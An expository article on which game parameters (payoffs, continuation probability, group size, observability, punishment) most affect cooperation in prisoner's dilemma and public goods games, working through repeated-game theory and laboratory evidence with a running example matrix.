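# Designing institutions that promote cooperation in social dilemmas: which game parameters matter most and how to find out

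## Social dilemmas and the parameters a designer can change

In a social dilemma, each person does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Dawes (1980) defined it this way in *Social Dilemmas*, using the example of Eugene, Oregon, where residents are asked to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. Each of them gains by driving, since one car adds almost nothing to the smog and a cyclist breathes everyone else's exhaust. Yet all are worse off when everyone drives than when nobody does. Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) point out in *Predicting Human Cooperation* that the upkeep of a shared rural water system has the same structure. Each household would rather somebody else paid for the repairs, but if most households act on that preference, the system breaks down. Some researchers find the definition too strict; Van Lange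 (2013) notes that it leaves out other situations in which self-interest and collective interest conflict.

Here, an institution is a set of rules that fixes the parameters of such an interaction: what people earn, how long they deal with one another, what they know and what sanctions they face. Changing the rules can change how many people cooperate. A designer usually has one budget and several parameters to change, so needs to know which matters most. For the water system, Nay and Vorobeychik ask whether it is better to raise the benefit of mutual cooperation compared with mutual neglect, or compared with being the only household that pays.

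### Two standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns T for defecting on a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, because each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (T > R and P > S), but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) explains that without this condition, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout.

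The running example will be one of the eight matrices that Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave participants in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 500 | S = 90 |
| Defect | T = 800 | P = 200 |

Taking turns would earn each player an average of 445 in this game, less than the 500 from steady cooperation, so both conditions hold. Anyone interested only in money would defect. Yet 36% of the students at the University of Nottingham cooperated, as did 47% of the workers whom Gächter and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups played all eight games. Among other Mechanical Turk workers who played only this game, 59% cooperated. The payoffs were the same in all three cases, which is a reason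 to be cautious about attributing too much of the cooperation to them.

For larger groups the usual model is the linear public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment e and contributes some part c of it to a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by M and shares it equally. Player i then earns

e − c_i + m(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N), where m = M/N.

The quantity m is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), what each member receives for every unit that anyone contributes. The game is a social dilemma when m is below 1, so a player who contributes a coin gets back less than a coin, and mN is above 1, so the group as a whole gets back more. For example, four players with 20 coins each and a multiplier of 1.6 have an MPCR of 0.4. If all contribute everything, each ends with 32 coins; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider among three full contributors ends with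 44, and a lone full contributor ends with 8.

If the common good becomes valuable enough, individual and collective interest coincide and the dilemma disappears. Heckathorn (1996) describes a point at which defectors would lose more from the smaller collective good than they save by not contributing. In the linear public goods game, this happens once the marginal per capita return (MPCR) exceeds 1.

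### What an institution can set

Experimenters vary a fairly stable list of features, and most of them have counterparts outside the laboratory.

- Payoffs. A designer can subsidise cooperators, tax defectors or insure people against being the only one to cooperate. The economist Friederike Mengel suggests direct transfers or information campaigns to reduce the risk of cooperating; a transfer to lone cooperators would raise S.
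- Length, and certainty about the end. An experimenter can announce a fixed number of rounds, or set a continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that the same players play another. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so δ = 0.75 gives four on average. A grazing permit for exactly ten seasons differs in this way from one that renews every year until somebody revokes it.
- Group size. A metropolitan area can provide policing through one large department or through many small municipal ones, which changes how many residents share each service.
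- The return on contributions. An employer who matches staff donations to a local charity raises it.
- What people can observe. A Californian programme to prevent blackouts put sign-up sheets in apartment buildings, the Harvard Gazette reported, so that neighbours could see who had joined. In the laboratory, experimenters can also introduce error, by flipping a player's choice with some fixed probability.
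- Communication. Water producers on the Californian coast who were overdrawing the same groundwater basin met every month in a private association.
- Reward and punishment. The utility behind the blackout programme had earlier offered people $25 to join. Irrigation associations commonly fine members who take water out of turn.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 parameters, including whether a player's coins start in the private account or the common fund, and whether players can contribute some of their coins or must contribute all or none.

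Some of these features cannot be varied independently. Gale and Kirley show that when a group grows, either the MPCR or the multiplier can stay constant, but not both. If the four-person group above doubles to eight and the MPCR stays at 0.4, the multiplier has to rise from 1.6 to 3.2, and full cooperation becomes far more valuable. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the MPCR falls to 0.2, and contributors lose more on each unit they give. An experiment on group size therefore also tests the effect of changing the MPCR or the multiplier, and the experimenter has to choose which.

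### Describing the payoffs

Researchers seldom compare the payoffs T, R, P and S directly, and instead use several different indices. Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale the matrix so that mutual defection yields 0 and mutual cooperation yields 1. This leaves two numbers, the gain g from defecting on a cooperator and the loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector. In the theory of repeated games, g, ℓ and δ together determine when cooperation can be worthwhile. The K-index, which Nay and Vorobeychik call r1, is the gain from mutual cooperation as a share of the whole payoff range. Their r2 is the amount a cooperator gains if the other player also cooperates, as a share of the same range. Gächter and colleagues use three indices from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018). RISK is the proportional loss from cooperating with a defector, TEMPT is the gain from defecting on a cooperator relative to T, and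 EFF is the gain from mutual cooperation relative to R.

The table gives all seven for the example matrix and for four variants, each of which changes one payoff by 100 in the direction that should favour cooperation.

| Index | Formula | Example | T cut to 700 | R raised to 600 | P cut to 100 | S raised to 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
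| ℓ | (P − S)/(R − P) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| K-index (r1) | (R − P)/(T − S) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| r2 | (R − S)/(T − S) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| RISK | (P − S)/P | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| TEMPT | (T − R)/T | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| EFF | (R − P)/R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Changing any one payoff changes at least four of the indices, and raising R changes all of them except RISK. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which Charness and colleagues raised R and cooperation rose. The players may have responded to the larger gain from cooperating, the smaller temptation, or both, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Experiments that vary only P likewise cannot separate the effect of RISK from that of EFF. To isolate one index, an experimenter has to change at least two payoffs together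 or choose the payoff carefully, as Gächter and colleagues did in building their eight games.

Raising S, the payoff of a lone cooperator, should make cooperation safer, and in the S column ℓ and RISK both fall as expected. But r2 also falls, from 0.58 to 0.51, although a higher r2 is supposed to favour cooperation. This happens because r2 equals (1 + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), so for a given g it rises when exploitation hurts the cooperator more. A designer who wants to raise r2 should therefore do so by changing R or T, not by lowering S. The K-index, which equals 1/(1 + g + ℓ), avoids this problem, but very different games can have the same K-index.

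RISK, TEMPT and EFF also have a weakness, which Gächter and colleagues acknowledge. These measures stay the same if every payoff doubles but change if every payoff rises by a constant, as when participants receive a larger fee for turning up. Adding 100 to each cell of the example lowers RISK from 0.55 to 0.37 but leaves g, ℓ, K and r2 unchanged.

In the linear public goods game, a contribution costs the giver the same amount whatever the others do. If everyone gives all or nothing, g and ℓ are therefore always equal (both are 1 in the four-person example), so experiments with this game cannot separate the effects of temptation and risk.

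### What "matters most" can mean

Even if an experimenter measured the effects of several parameters without error, their ranking would still depend on how effect size is defined. A regression coefficient gives the effect per unit, while multiplying it by the parameter's range gives the effect across the games tested. Among the Nottingham students, Gächter and colleagues estimated that a rise of 0.1 in TEMPT lowered cooperation by 4.1 percentage points and that a rise of 0.1 in EFF increased it by 2.5 points, so TEMPT had the larger effect per unit. But in the eight games TEMPT ran only from 0.17 to 0.38, while EFF ran from 0.20 to 0.60. Over those ranges, the effects are about 8.5 points for TEMPT and 9.8 for EFF, which reverses the order. Among the Mechanical Turk workers who played all eight games, TEMPT had the larger effect by either measure.

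Units can mislead even more when the parameters are of different kinds. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. In the first repeated game that people played, cooperation in the opening round rose by 0.17 per unit of δ and fell by 0.08 per unit of g. But a full unit of δ is the entire distance from a game played once to a game that never ends, whereas g ran from 0.09 to 2.57 across the experiments. Over the tested ranges, the effects are roughly 17 points for δ and 20 for g. (This treats the effects as constant, which they are not quite.)

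For policy, what matters is how a parameter affects cooperation over the range a designer can feasibly change, and experimenters do not choose their ranges to suit a particular village. Alsobay and colleagues varied group size from 2 to 20 players and game length from 1 to 30 rounds. A water committee may be unable to change its size but have considerable control over how often it meets.

Another approach is to measure how much of the variation in cooperation a parameter accounts for. The K-index accounts for 26% of the variation across the 24 average cooperation rates (eight games, three samples) in the data of Gächter and colleagues. Such shares depend on how widely each parameter varied in the data, so a powerful parameter that every experimenter held fixed would account for none of the variation. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs of a fitted model to see how its output responds,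 offers variance-based and rank-based measures, but these also depend on the input ranges the analyst chooses.

To find out which parameters were most useful for prediction, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how well groups would do with punishment available. They then shuffled the values of one parameter at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling communication increased the error by 60%. Shuffling the MPCR made hardly any difference, but a higher MPCR consistently improved the predicted outcome, so an official who could change only the return on contributions would still have some reason to raise it.

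Of all these measures, a designer probably needs effect per unit of cost over the feasible range. Yoeli, Rand and colleagues found in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* that making participation in the blackout programme observable tripled it, an effect more than four times that of the $25 payment. The sheet of paper in a lobby that made participation observable was also much cheaper than $25 a head, so the difference in effect per dollar must be even larger. Laboratory experiments are a poor source of such comparisons, because changing one parameter in the software costs the same as changing any other.

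### Cooperation is not the same as efficiency

In theory, a large enough penalty removes the dilemma. If every defector in the example matrix is fined 301, T falls to 499 and P to −101. Cooperation then has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and the payoffs follow the order R > T > S > P, which Heckathorn gives for a game with no dilemma. Dawes accepted this logic but objected that somebody has to pay for the rewards or the police. Everyone may then cooperate and still earn less than they would have by cooperating freely, and in some cases enforcement costs more than cooperation is worth. His example is a collective farm where part of each worker's output pays an agent, who could otherwise be farming, to stop that worker from selling produce privately.

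For this reason experimenters report efficiency alongside cooperation. (It is an outcome, unlike the index EFF, which describes the payoffs before anyone has played.) The usual measure divides a group's earnings, net of all sanctions, by what full cooperation would have earned. Its drawback is that a group of complete defectors scores 0.5 when the multiplier is 2 and 0.25 when it is 4, for identical behaviour. Alsobay and colleagues therefore also compute

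normalized efficiency = (earnings − earnings under full defection) / (earnings under full cooperation − earnings under full defection),

which gives full defection 0 and full cooperation 1. It falls below 0 if members punish one another and contribute nothing.

The two outcomes can move in opposite directions. In the first wave of their experiment, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In the four-person game, a rise of seven percentage points in contributions puts 5.6 more coins into the fund each round, which leaves the group 3.4 coins better off after multiplication. If just one player per round spends a coin to take three from a free rider, the group loses four coins, which is more than it gained.

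In these games, the coins that players lose to punishment go to no one. A fine paid to a treasury moves money instead of destroying it, so the laboratory figures may overstate what ordinary fines cost a community, though they also leave out inspectors' wages.

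## What repeated-game theory says about each parameter

Game theorists have formulas that combine the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with its length. For example, a designer can use them to compare the effects of a smaller temptation to defect and a longer relationship. In these formulas, theorists assume that players want only money. The Nottingham students who cooperated in a single-round game show that many people don't fit this assumption, but the formulas still describe the incentives an institution creates.

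### Games with a known last round

Players who want only money defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and they also defect in every round of a repeated one if both know which round is the last. Suppose they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, cooperating cannot affect later play, so both defect. In round nine, they know that both will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It applies to any known number of rounds, so by this argument extending a ten-season grazing permit to twenty seasons would not increase cooperation.

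The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces this way of reasoning to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens first would like his neighbour's help today in exchange for helping him tomorrow. But once his own harvest is in, he has no reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

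When the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, whatever happened earlier. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires the strategies to be best replies from every point the game could reach, including points the players never get to. This requirement rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

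The argument needs strong assumptions about what players know. Each must be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they must also keep this belief despite contrary evidence, so that even after a long run of mutual cooperation, each still expects the other to defect in the next round. Under weaker assumptions, cooperation can be rational. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) for players who are uncertain about each other's options, motives or behaviour. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* has a similar result for players who very nearly have common knowledge of the number of rounds.

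These results explain why cooperation can occur in finite games, but they do not predict how much will occur. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a tiny probability of irrationality can support almost any outcome in a long finite game, depending on the kind of irrationality assumed.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a model in which the number of rounds matters again. A player in this model follows a rule such as "cooperate until somebody defects" with the same probability in every round. The player cannot plan to break the rule only at the end, because lowering the probability for the last round lowers it for all the earlier ones too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, cooperation is then stable in any game of three or more rounds. The example matrix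 has the same g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, so its minimum is also three rounds.

### Games with an uncertain ending

If the continuation probability δ is above zero after every round, no round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. A player can then make cooperation conditional on the other's behaviour. The simplest way is the grim trigger strategy ("grim"), in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round.

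To find out when two grim players have no reason to deviate, take the rescaled payoffs, in which mutual defection yields 0 and mutual cooperation yields 1. Two players who follow grim each expect to earn 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A player who instead defects at once earns 1 + g in that round and 0 in every later one, because the other player never cooperates again. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

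1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change the comparison, since the expected future is the same in every round that the players reach. The threat is also credible, because if one player is going to defect for ever, the other's best reply is to defect for ever too. Because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection, no milder strategy can sustain mutual cooperation at a lower δ.

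Since 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds, the condition is that the game must last at least 1 + g rounds on average. For the example matrix that means two rounds, or δ = 0.50. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used a matrix with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and set R at 32, 40 or 48. The corresponding thresholds are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08, so at R = 48 even a small chance of a second round is enough.

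The payoff to a lone cooperator, S, does not appear in the condition, because a player who is certain that the other follows grim never expects to be the only one cooperating. If only this threshold mattered, insuring people against exploitation would do nothing to promote cooperation.

### The folk theorem

Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is one of many equilibria. The folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can earn any combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that some pattern of play produces it and each player gets more than the minimum the others can force on them. In a prisoner's dilemma that minimum is P, because a player who always defects cannot earn less. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium with players who discount the future. It holds for every two-player game, and for larger groups under an extra condition.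 For the prisoner's dilemma, an older and simpler version by Friedman is enough. In this version, players respond to any deviation by switching permanently to mutual defection, the equilibrium of the single round.

In the example matrix, each player can secure 200 per round. Steady cooperation at 500 each can be an equilibrium, and so can taking turns at exploitation, for an average of 445 each. Another possible equilibrium has one player always cooperating while the other defects in seven rounds out of ten, so that the exploiter averages 710 and the other player 213. Because 213 is still more than 200, a patient enough player would accept it rather than set off permanent defection. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, for any value of δ.

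Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", as Dal Bó and Fréchette recall in their survey. It can be a problem for a designer, because the theorem gives no reason to expect more cooperation at δ = 0.9 than at δ = 0.6 once both are above the threshold. Many economists assume that players will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them. Under that assumption, only the threshold g/(1 + g) matters, but the experiments in the survey contradict it, since people often defect when they could sustain cooperation.

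### Doubt about the other player

Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, objected that the usual models ignore S, the payoff a player gets from cooperating when the other defects. Real players are seldom certain that the other will cooperate, and a player with doubts has to consider S.

Suppose before the first round each player chooses between grim and always defecting. For the example matrix with δ = 0.75, or four rounds on average, the table shows how much more a player expects to earn over the whole game than under constant mutual defection.

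| Your strategy | The other follows grim | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1,200 | −110 |
| Always defect | 600 | 0 |

Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, so the players have a coordination problem. Grim earns 600 more than always defecting if the other player follows grim, and 110 less if the other player always defects, because a grim player loses P − S in the first round and then defects as well. In the rescaled payoffs, the gain is δ/(1 − δ) − g and the loss is ℓ.

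John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between equilibria in games like this. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to somebody who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Grim is therefore risk dominant when the gain is at least as large as the cost:

δ/(1 − δ) − g ≥ ℓ, or equivalently δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

The K-index, which Anatol Rapoport devised in the 1960s, depends only on the payoffs. It equals 1/(1 + g + ℓ), so cooperation becomes risk dominant when the chance of continuation reaches exactly 1 − K. For the example matrix, K is 0.42 and this threshold is 0.58, which corresponds to an average of 2.4 rounds, compared with 2 at the equilibrium threshold. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, the three equilibrium thresholds are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08, and the corresponding risk-dominance thresholds are 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39. In one of the six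 treatments, R is 40 and δ is 0.5, so cooperation is an equilibrium but is not risk dominant.

Others have reached the same threshold by different routes, which makes it seem less arbitrary to reduce a game with infinitely many strategies to two and assume even odds. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels derived it from axioms in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Breitmoser (2013) showed in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* that above the threshold there is an equilibrium that survives small changes in the players' preferences and imperfect observation of their moves. In that equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise after anything else.

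Risk dominance still gives only a yes or a no. To get a matter of degree, one can drop the even odds and work out how optimistic a player has to be. Let p be the probability that the other follows grim. Choosing grim pays when

p × (δ/(1 − δ) − g) ≥ (1 − p) × ℓ.

The value of p at which the two sides are equal is the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the gain, ℓ/(ℓ + δ/(1 − δ) − g). Multiplying top and bottom by 1 − δ gives the usual form:

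SizeBAD = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

SizeBAD is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, which is the range of beliefs for which defecting is the better choice. In the example it is 110/(110 + 600), or 0.155, so cooperating is better if a player believes the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is more than about one in six. Cooperation is risk dominant when SizeBAD is below one half. If δ is below g/(1 + g), always defecting earns more than grim even against a grim player, and SizeBAD is 1 by definition. In the pooled experiments, cooperation falls as SizeBAD rises, mainly where cooperation is risk dominant.

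Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) point out in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* that a single number of this kind is most useful when a policy makes several changes that have opposing effects. Suppose a reform raises R by 60 in the example matrix but makes relationships shorter, so that δ falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The cost of misplaced trust is still 110 and the gain is still 600, so SizeBAD stays at 0.155. By either threshold, however, the reform is an improvement, because both thresholds fall by more than δ does.

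### Five changes to the example matrix

The table below compares five changes to the example matrix, starting from δ = 0.75. Its values come from the formulas, not from experiments. "Cost" is the number of points grim loses against a constant defector, and "gain" is the number it gains against another grim player. Lower values of both thresholds and of SizeBAD favour cooperation.

| Change | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cost | Gain | SizeBAD |
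|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.58 | 110 | 600 | 0.155 |
| Cut T by 60 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 110 | 660 | 0.143 |
| Raise S by 60 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 50 | 600 | 0.077 |
| Raise R by 60 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 110 | 840 | 0.116 |
| Lower P by 60 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 50 | 780 | 0.060 |
| Raise δ to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 110 | 900 | 0.109 |

Suppose a water committee can either reduce what a household gains by shirking while the others work (T) or compensate a household that finds itself working alone (S). Three reasonable criteria rank these options differently. Reducing the gain from shirking is better by the equilibrium threshold, which compensation doesn't affect. Both options have the same effect on the risk-dominance threshold, so neither is better by that criterion. Compensation is far better by SizeBAD, which it lowers more than six times as much as reducing the gain from shirking does.

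The criteria disagree because they combine the cost and the gain differently. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the gain is positive, whatever the cost. Risk dominance depends on the gain minus the cost, so adding 60 points to the gain has the same effect as taking 60 off the cost. SizeBAD depends on the ratio between the two. Taking 60 off a cost of 110 cuts it by more than half, while adding 60 to a gain of 600 raises it by only a tenth, so the change in cost affects SizeBAD more.

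The other three changes make the rankings diverge further. Raising δ does not move the thresholds but increases the margin by which δ exceeds them, so comparing margins is fairer. By the margin over the equilibrium threshold, the order from best to worst is R, T, δ, P, S. By the margin over the risk-dominance threshold, R and P tie for first, δ follows, and T and S tie for last. By SizeBAD, the order is P, S, δ, R, T.

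For small changes of equal size, raising the lone cooperator's payoff, S, reduces SizeBAD more than cutting the temptation payoff, T, exactly when cooperation is already risk dominant. At δ = 0.52, where the example game lasts just over two rounds on average, SizeBAD is 0.81. Cutting T by 60 reduces it to 0.56, but raising S by 60 only reduces it to 0.67. At δ = 0.48, raising S has no effect, because always defecting earns more than grim even against a grim player. Cutting T by 60 makes cooperation an equilibrium and reduces SizeBAD from 1 to 0.75. The best payoff to change therefore depends on how long the relationship is likely to last, and a designer who tests each parameter at a single value of δ could miss this interaction.

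Actual rules usually change more than one payoff. A fine of 60 on everyone who defects lowers both T and P, and a bonus of 60 for everyone who cooperates raises both R and S. In the example matrix, the two produce identical values of g and ℓ, so they score the same on every criterion, with a SizeBAD of 0.056. But the formulas don't account for what each rule costs. Nobody pays the fine if it works, whereas a successful bonus has to be paid to everyone in every round. The separate changes in the table also differ in cost. Raising S by 60 costs nothing while both players cooperate, but raising R by 60 costs 120 a round.

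### Assumptions behind the criteria

The criteria assume that players care only about their own money and value a gamble at its average payoff. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the conclusions of their 2011 experiment hold under ordinary levels of risk aversion. Because the criteria depend on the payoffs only through g and ℓ, they also imply that rescaling the payoffs doesn't change behaviour. In the pooled data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, neither multiplying the payoffs nor adding a constant to them had a significant effect on cooperation, which supports this implication. The assumption that players are selfish is harder to defend. Someone who dislikes exploiting a cooperator is in effect playing with a lower T than the one in the matrix.

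Reducing the game to two strategies is a fairly mild simplification. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earns the same as grim against a constant defector, so replacing grim with it does not change the games in which cooperation is risk dominant. No cooperative strategy is less risky than grim when the other player always defects. People also seem to use only a few strategies. In the Dal Bó and Fréchette survey, always defecting, grim and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of 17 treatments.

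Perfect observation is a more serious restriction. With grim, a single slip, or a single move that the other player misreads, ends cooperation for good. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) compares grim with a strategy that returns to cooperation after both players have defected. If mistakes are rare and players are very patient, grim's basin of attraction against that strategy can be arbitrarily small. A low SizeBAD therefore doesn't guarantee that grim would survive in a population where people make errors and some of them forgive. However, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that patient players can still reach the same wide range of outcomes, including cooperation, when they see only a noisy public signal, provided, roughly, that the signal lets them tell one player's deviation from another's.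 A village that can measure only the total amount of water taken may not meet that condition.

Several parameters on the designer's list do not appear in these formulas, including what people can observe and whether they can talk. Group size is also missing from the two-player versions, though Vespa and colleagues have extended SizeBAD to larger groups. Communication matters because it can change beliefs without changing payoffs. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andres (2023) solves the inequality above for δ instead of p, which gives a threshold for δ at any level of trust p. This is the equilibrium threshold when p = 1 (complete certainty) and the risk-dominance threshold when p = 1/2. In his model, talking raises p above 1/2 but keeps it below 1, so the threshold lies between the two.

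This also affects which payoff a designer should change. The more players trust one another, the less a designer gains by raising S to protect them from betrayal. Suppose that after a conversation, the players in the example matrix each put the chance that the other will follow grim at 0.8. The δ they need falls from 0.58 to 0.52. Cutting T by 60 would now lower it to 0.47, while raising S by 60 would lower it only to 0.51. The two changes were equally effective when players put that chance at 0.5.

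## Experiments on payoffs in games played once

A player who cooperates early in a repeated game may only be trying to keep the other player cooperating. This makes it hard to tell how much the payoffs themselves matter, because the same payoffs give a stronger reason to defect in the last round than in the first. A game played once has no later rounds, so anyone who wants only money defects. If people cooperate more when an experimenter changes the payoffs, they must be responding to something besides their own earnings.

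Experience from earlier games can still affect people's choices. Many experimenters have people play a series of games, each with a new partner, and show them the result every time. Someone whose first partner defects may then defect against the next one, whatever the payoffs. To avoid this, an experimenter can withhold all results until the end or have each person play only one game.

Few experiments have systematically varied the payoffs of one-shot games. Charness and colleagues kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 and gave different groups an R of 3, 4, 5 or 6. Hashidate (2026) reports in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* that cooperation rose with R, from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. But a higher R both raises EFF (the gain from mutual cooperation) and lowers TEMPT (the temptation to defect), so the experiment does not separate their effects. In 2001, Ahn and colleagues came closer to separating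 the indices by holding R and P fixed and varying only T and S. They found that temptation had more effect than RISK, the loss from cooperating with a defector. However, they showed participants the result of each game, and those results affected later choices.

### The case for reducing risk

Mengel (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. RISK best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and TEMPT best explained those between finitely repeated games. The one-shot group consists of 73 games that people played once or with randomly changing partners. For these games, her estimates imply that raising RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 lowers cooperation by about nine percentage points, while changing TEMPT has almost no effect.

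In the LSE Business Review, Mengel argued that people usually fail to cooperate because they fear being exploited, not because they are greedy. She advised policy makers to reduce the risk of cooperating, through information campaigns or direct transfers, and thought this more promising than reducing the temptation to defect. The World Economic Forum later republished the post as *What stops us cooperating?* (2019).

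Mengel's example is the final of the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. They share it if both split, one takes everything if only that contestant steals, and neither gets anything if both steal. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, while the temptation to steal is half the jackpot. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often, which fits her account. But the game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because S equals P. It also fails the condition 2R > T + S, since the contestants' combined winnings are the same whether one or both of them split.

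### Dropping the games that are not dilemmas

Several games in Mengel's data have the same problem. Gächter and colleagues reran her regression on the games that meet one or both of the usual conditions. Their results include standard errors in brackets; the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
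| All | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
| T > R > P > S but not 2R > T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

With both conditions imposed, the RISK coefficient shrinks from −0.255 to −0.045 and is no longer statistically significant. But the conditions exclude half the games, and the standard error doubles, so this result doesn't show that risk has no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.21, which includes both zero and Mengel's original estimate.

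Gächter and colleagues considered this problem and looked separately at the 30 games that meet only the first condition. The RISK coefficient is about four times as large in those games as in the 36 that meet both conditions, so they suggest that risk matters mainly where 2R is no greater than T + S. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two coefficients (0.13) is smaller than its standard error (about 0.16).

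Removing seven games in which a lone cooperator does no worse than a mutual defector accounts for more than half of the fall in the RISK coefficient. Gächter and colleagues had good reason to exclude these games from a study of the prisoner's dilemma, but a transfer that covered a lone cooperator's whole loss would create such a game. Full insurance might therefore work even if partial insurance does not, though seven games from unrelated experiments are weak evidence for a policy.

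A meta-study is also limited because the original experimenters chose their payoffs for their own reasons and used different instructions, so an apparent effect of RISK may come from something else.

### Varying one index at a time

Gächter and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, with 1,993 participants in all. In the first, 62 Nottingham students each played 15 games in a laboratory and learned the results only at the end. RISK ranged from 0.04 to 1, TEMPT from 0.10 to 0.49 and EFF from 0.04 to 0.98, nearly the widest ranges possible without negative payoffs. Cooperation varied from 37% to 77%. Only EFF had a significant effect, with cooperation rising by four percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EFF.

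Cooperation varied more with P than with S in two sets of games. In the first, with T at £12, R at £10.80 and P at £4.80, the students cooperated 65% of the time when S, the payoff to a lone cooperator, was £4.60, 68% when it was £2.40 and 55% when it was zero. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the second, with S fixed at zero and the same T and R, lowering P from £8 to £0.20 raised cooperation from 44% to 77%.

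The 15 games include few pairs that differ in only one index. For the main experiments, Gächter and colleagues therefore chose a low and a high value for each index and built a game for each of the eight combinations. They kept R at 500, set TEMPT by making T either 600 or 800, and set EFF by making P either 200 or 400. They then chose S to give the required level of RISK. The running example from earlier sections is game 3.

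| Game | T | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | Students, all eight games | Mechanical Turk, all eight games | Mechanical Turk, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
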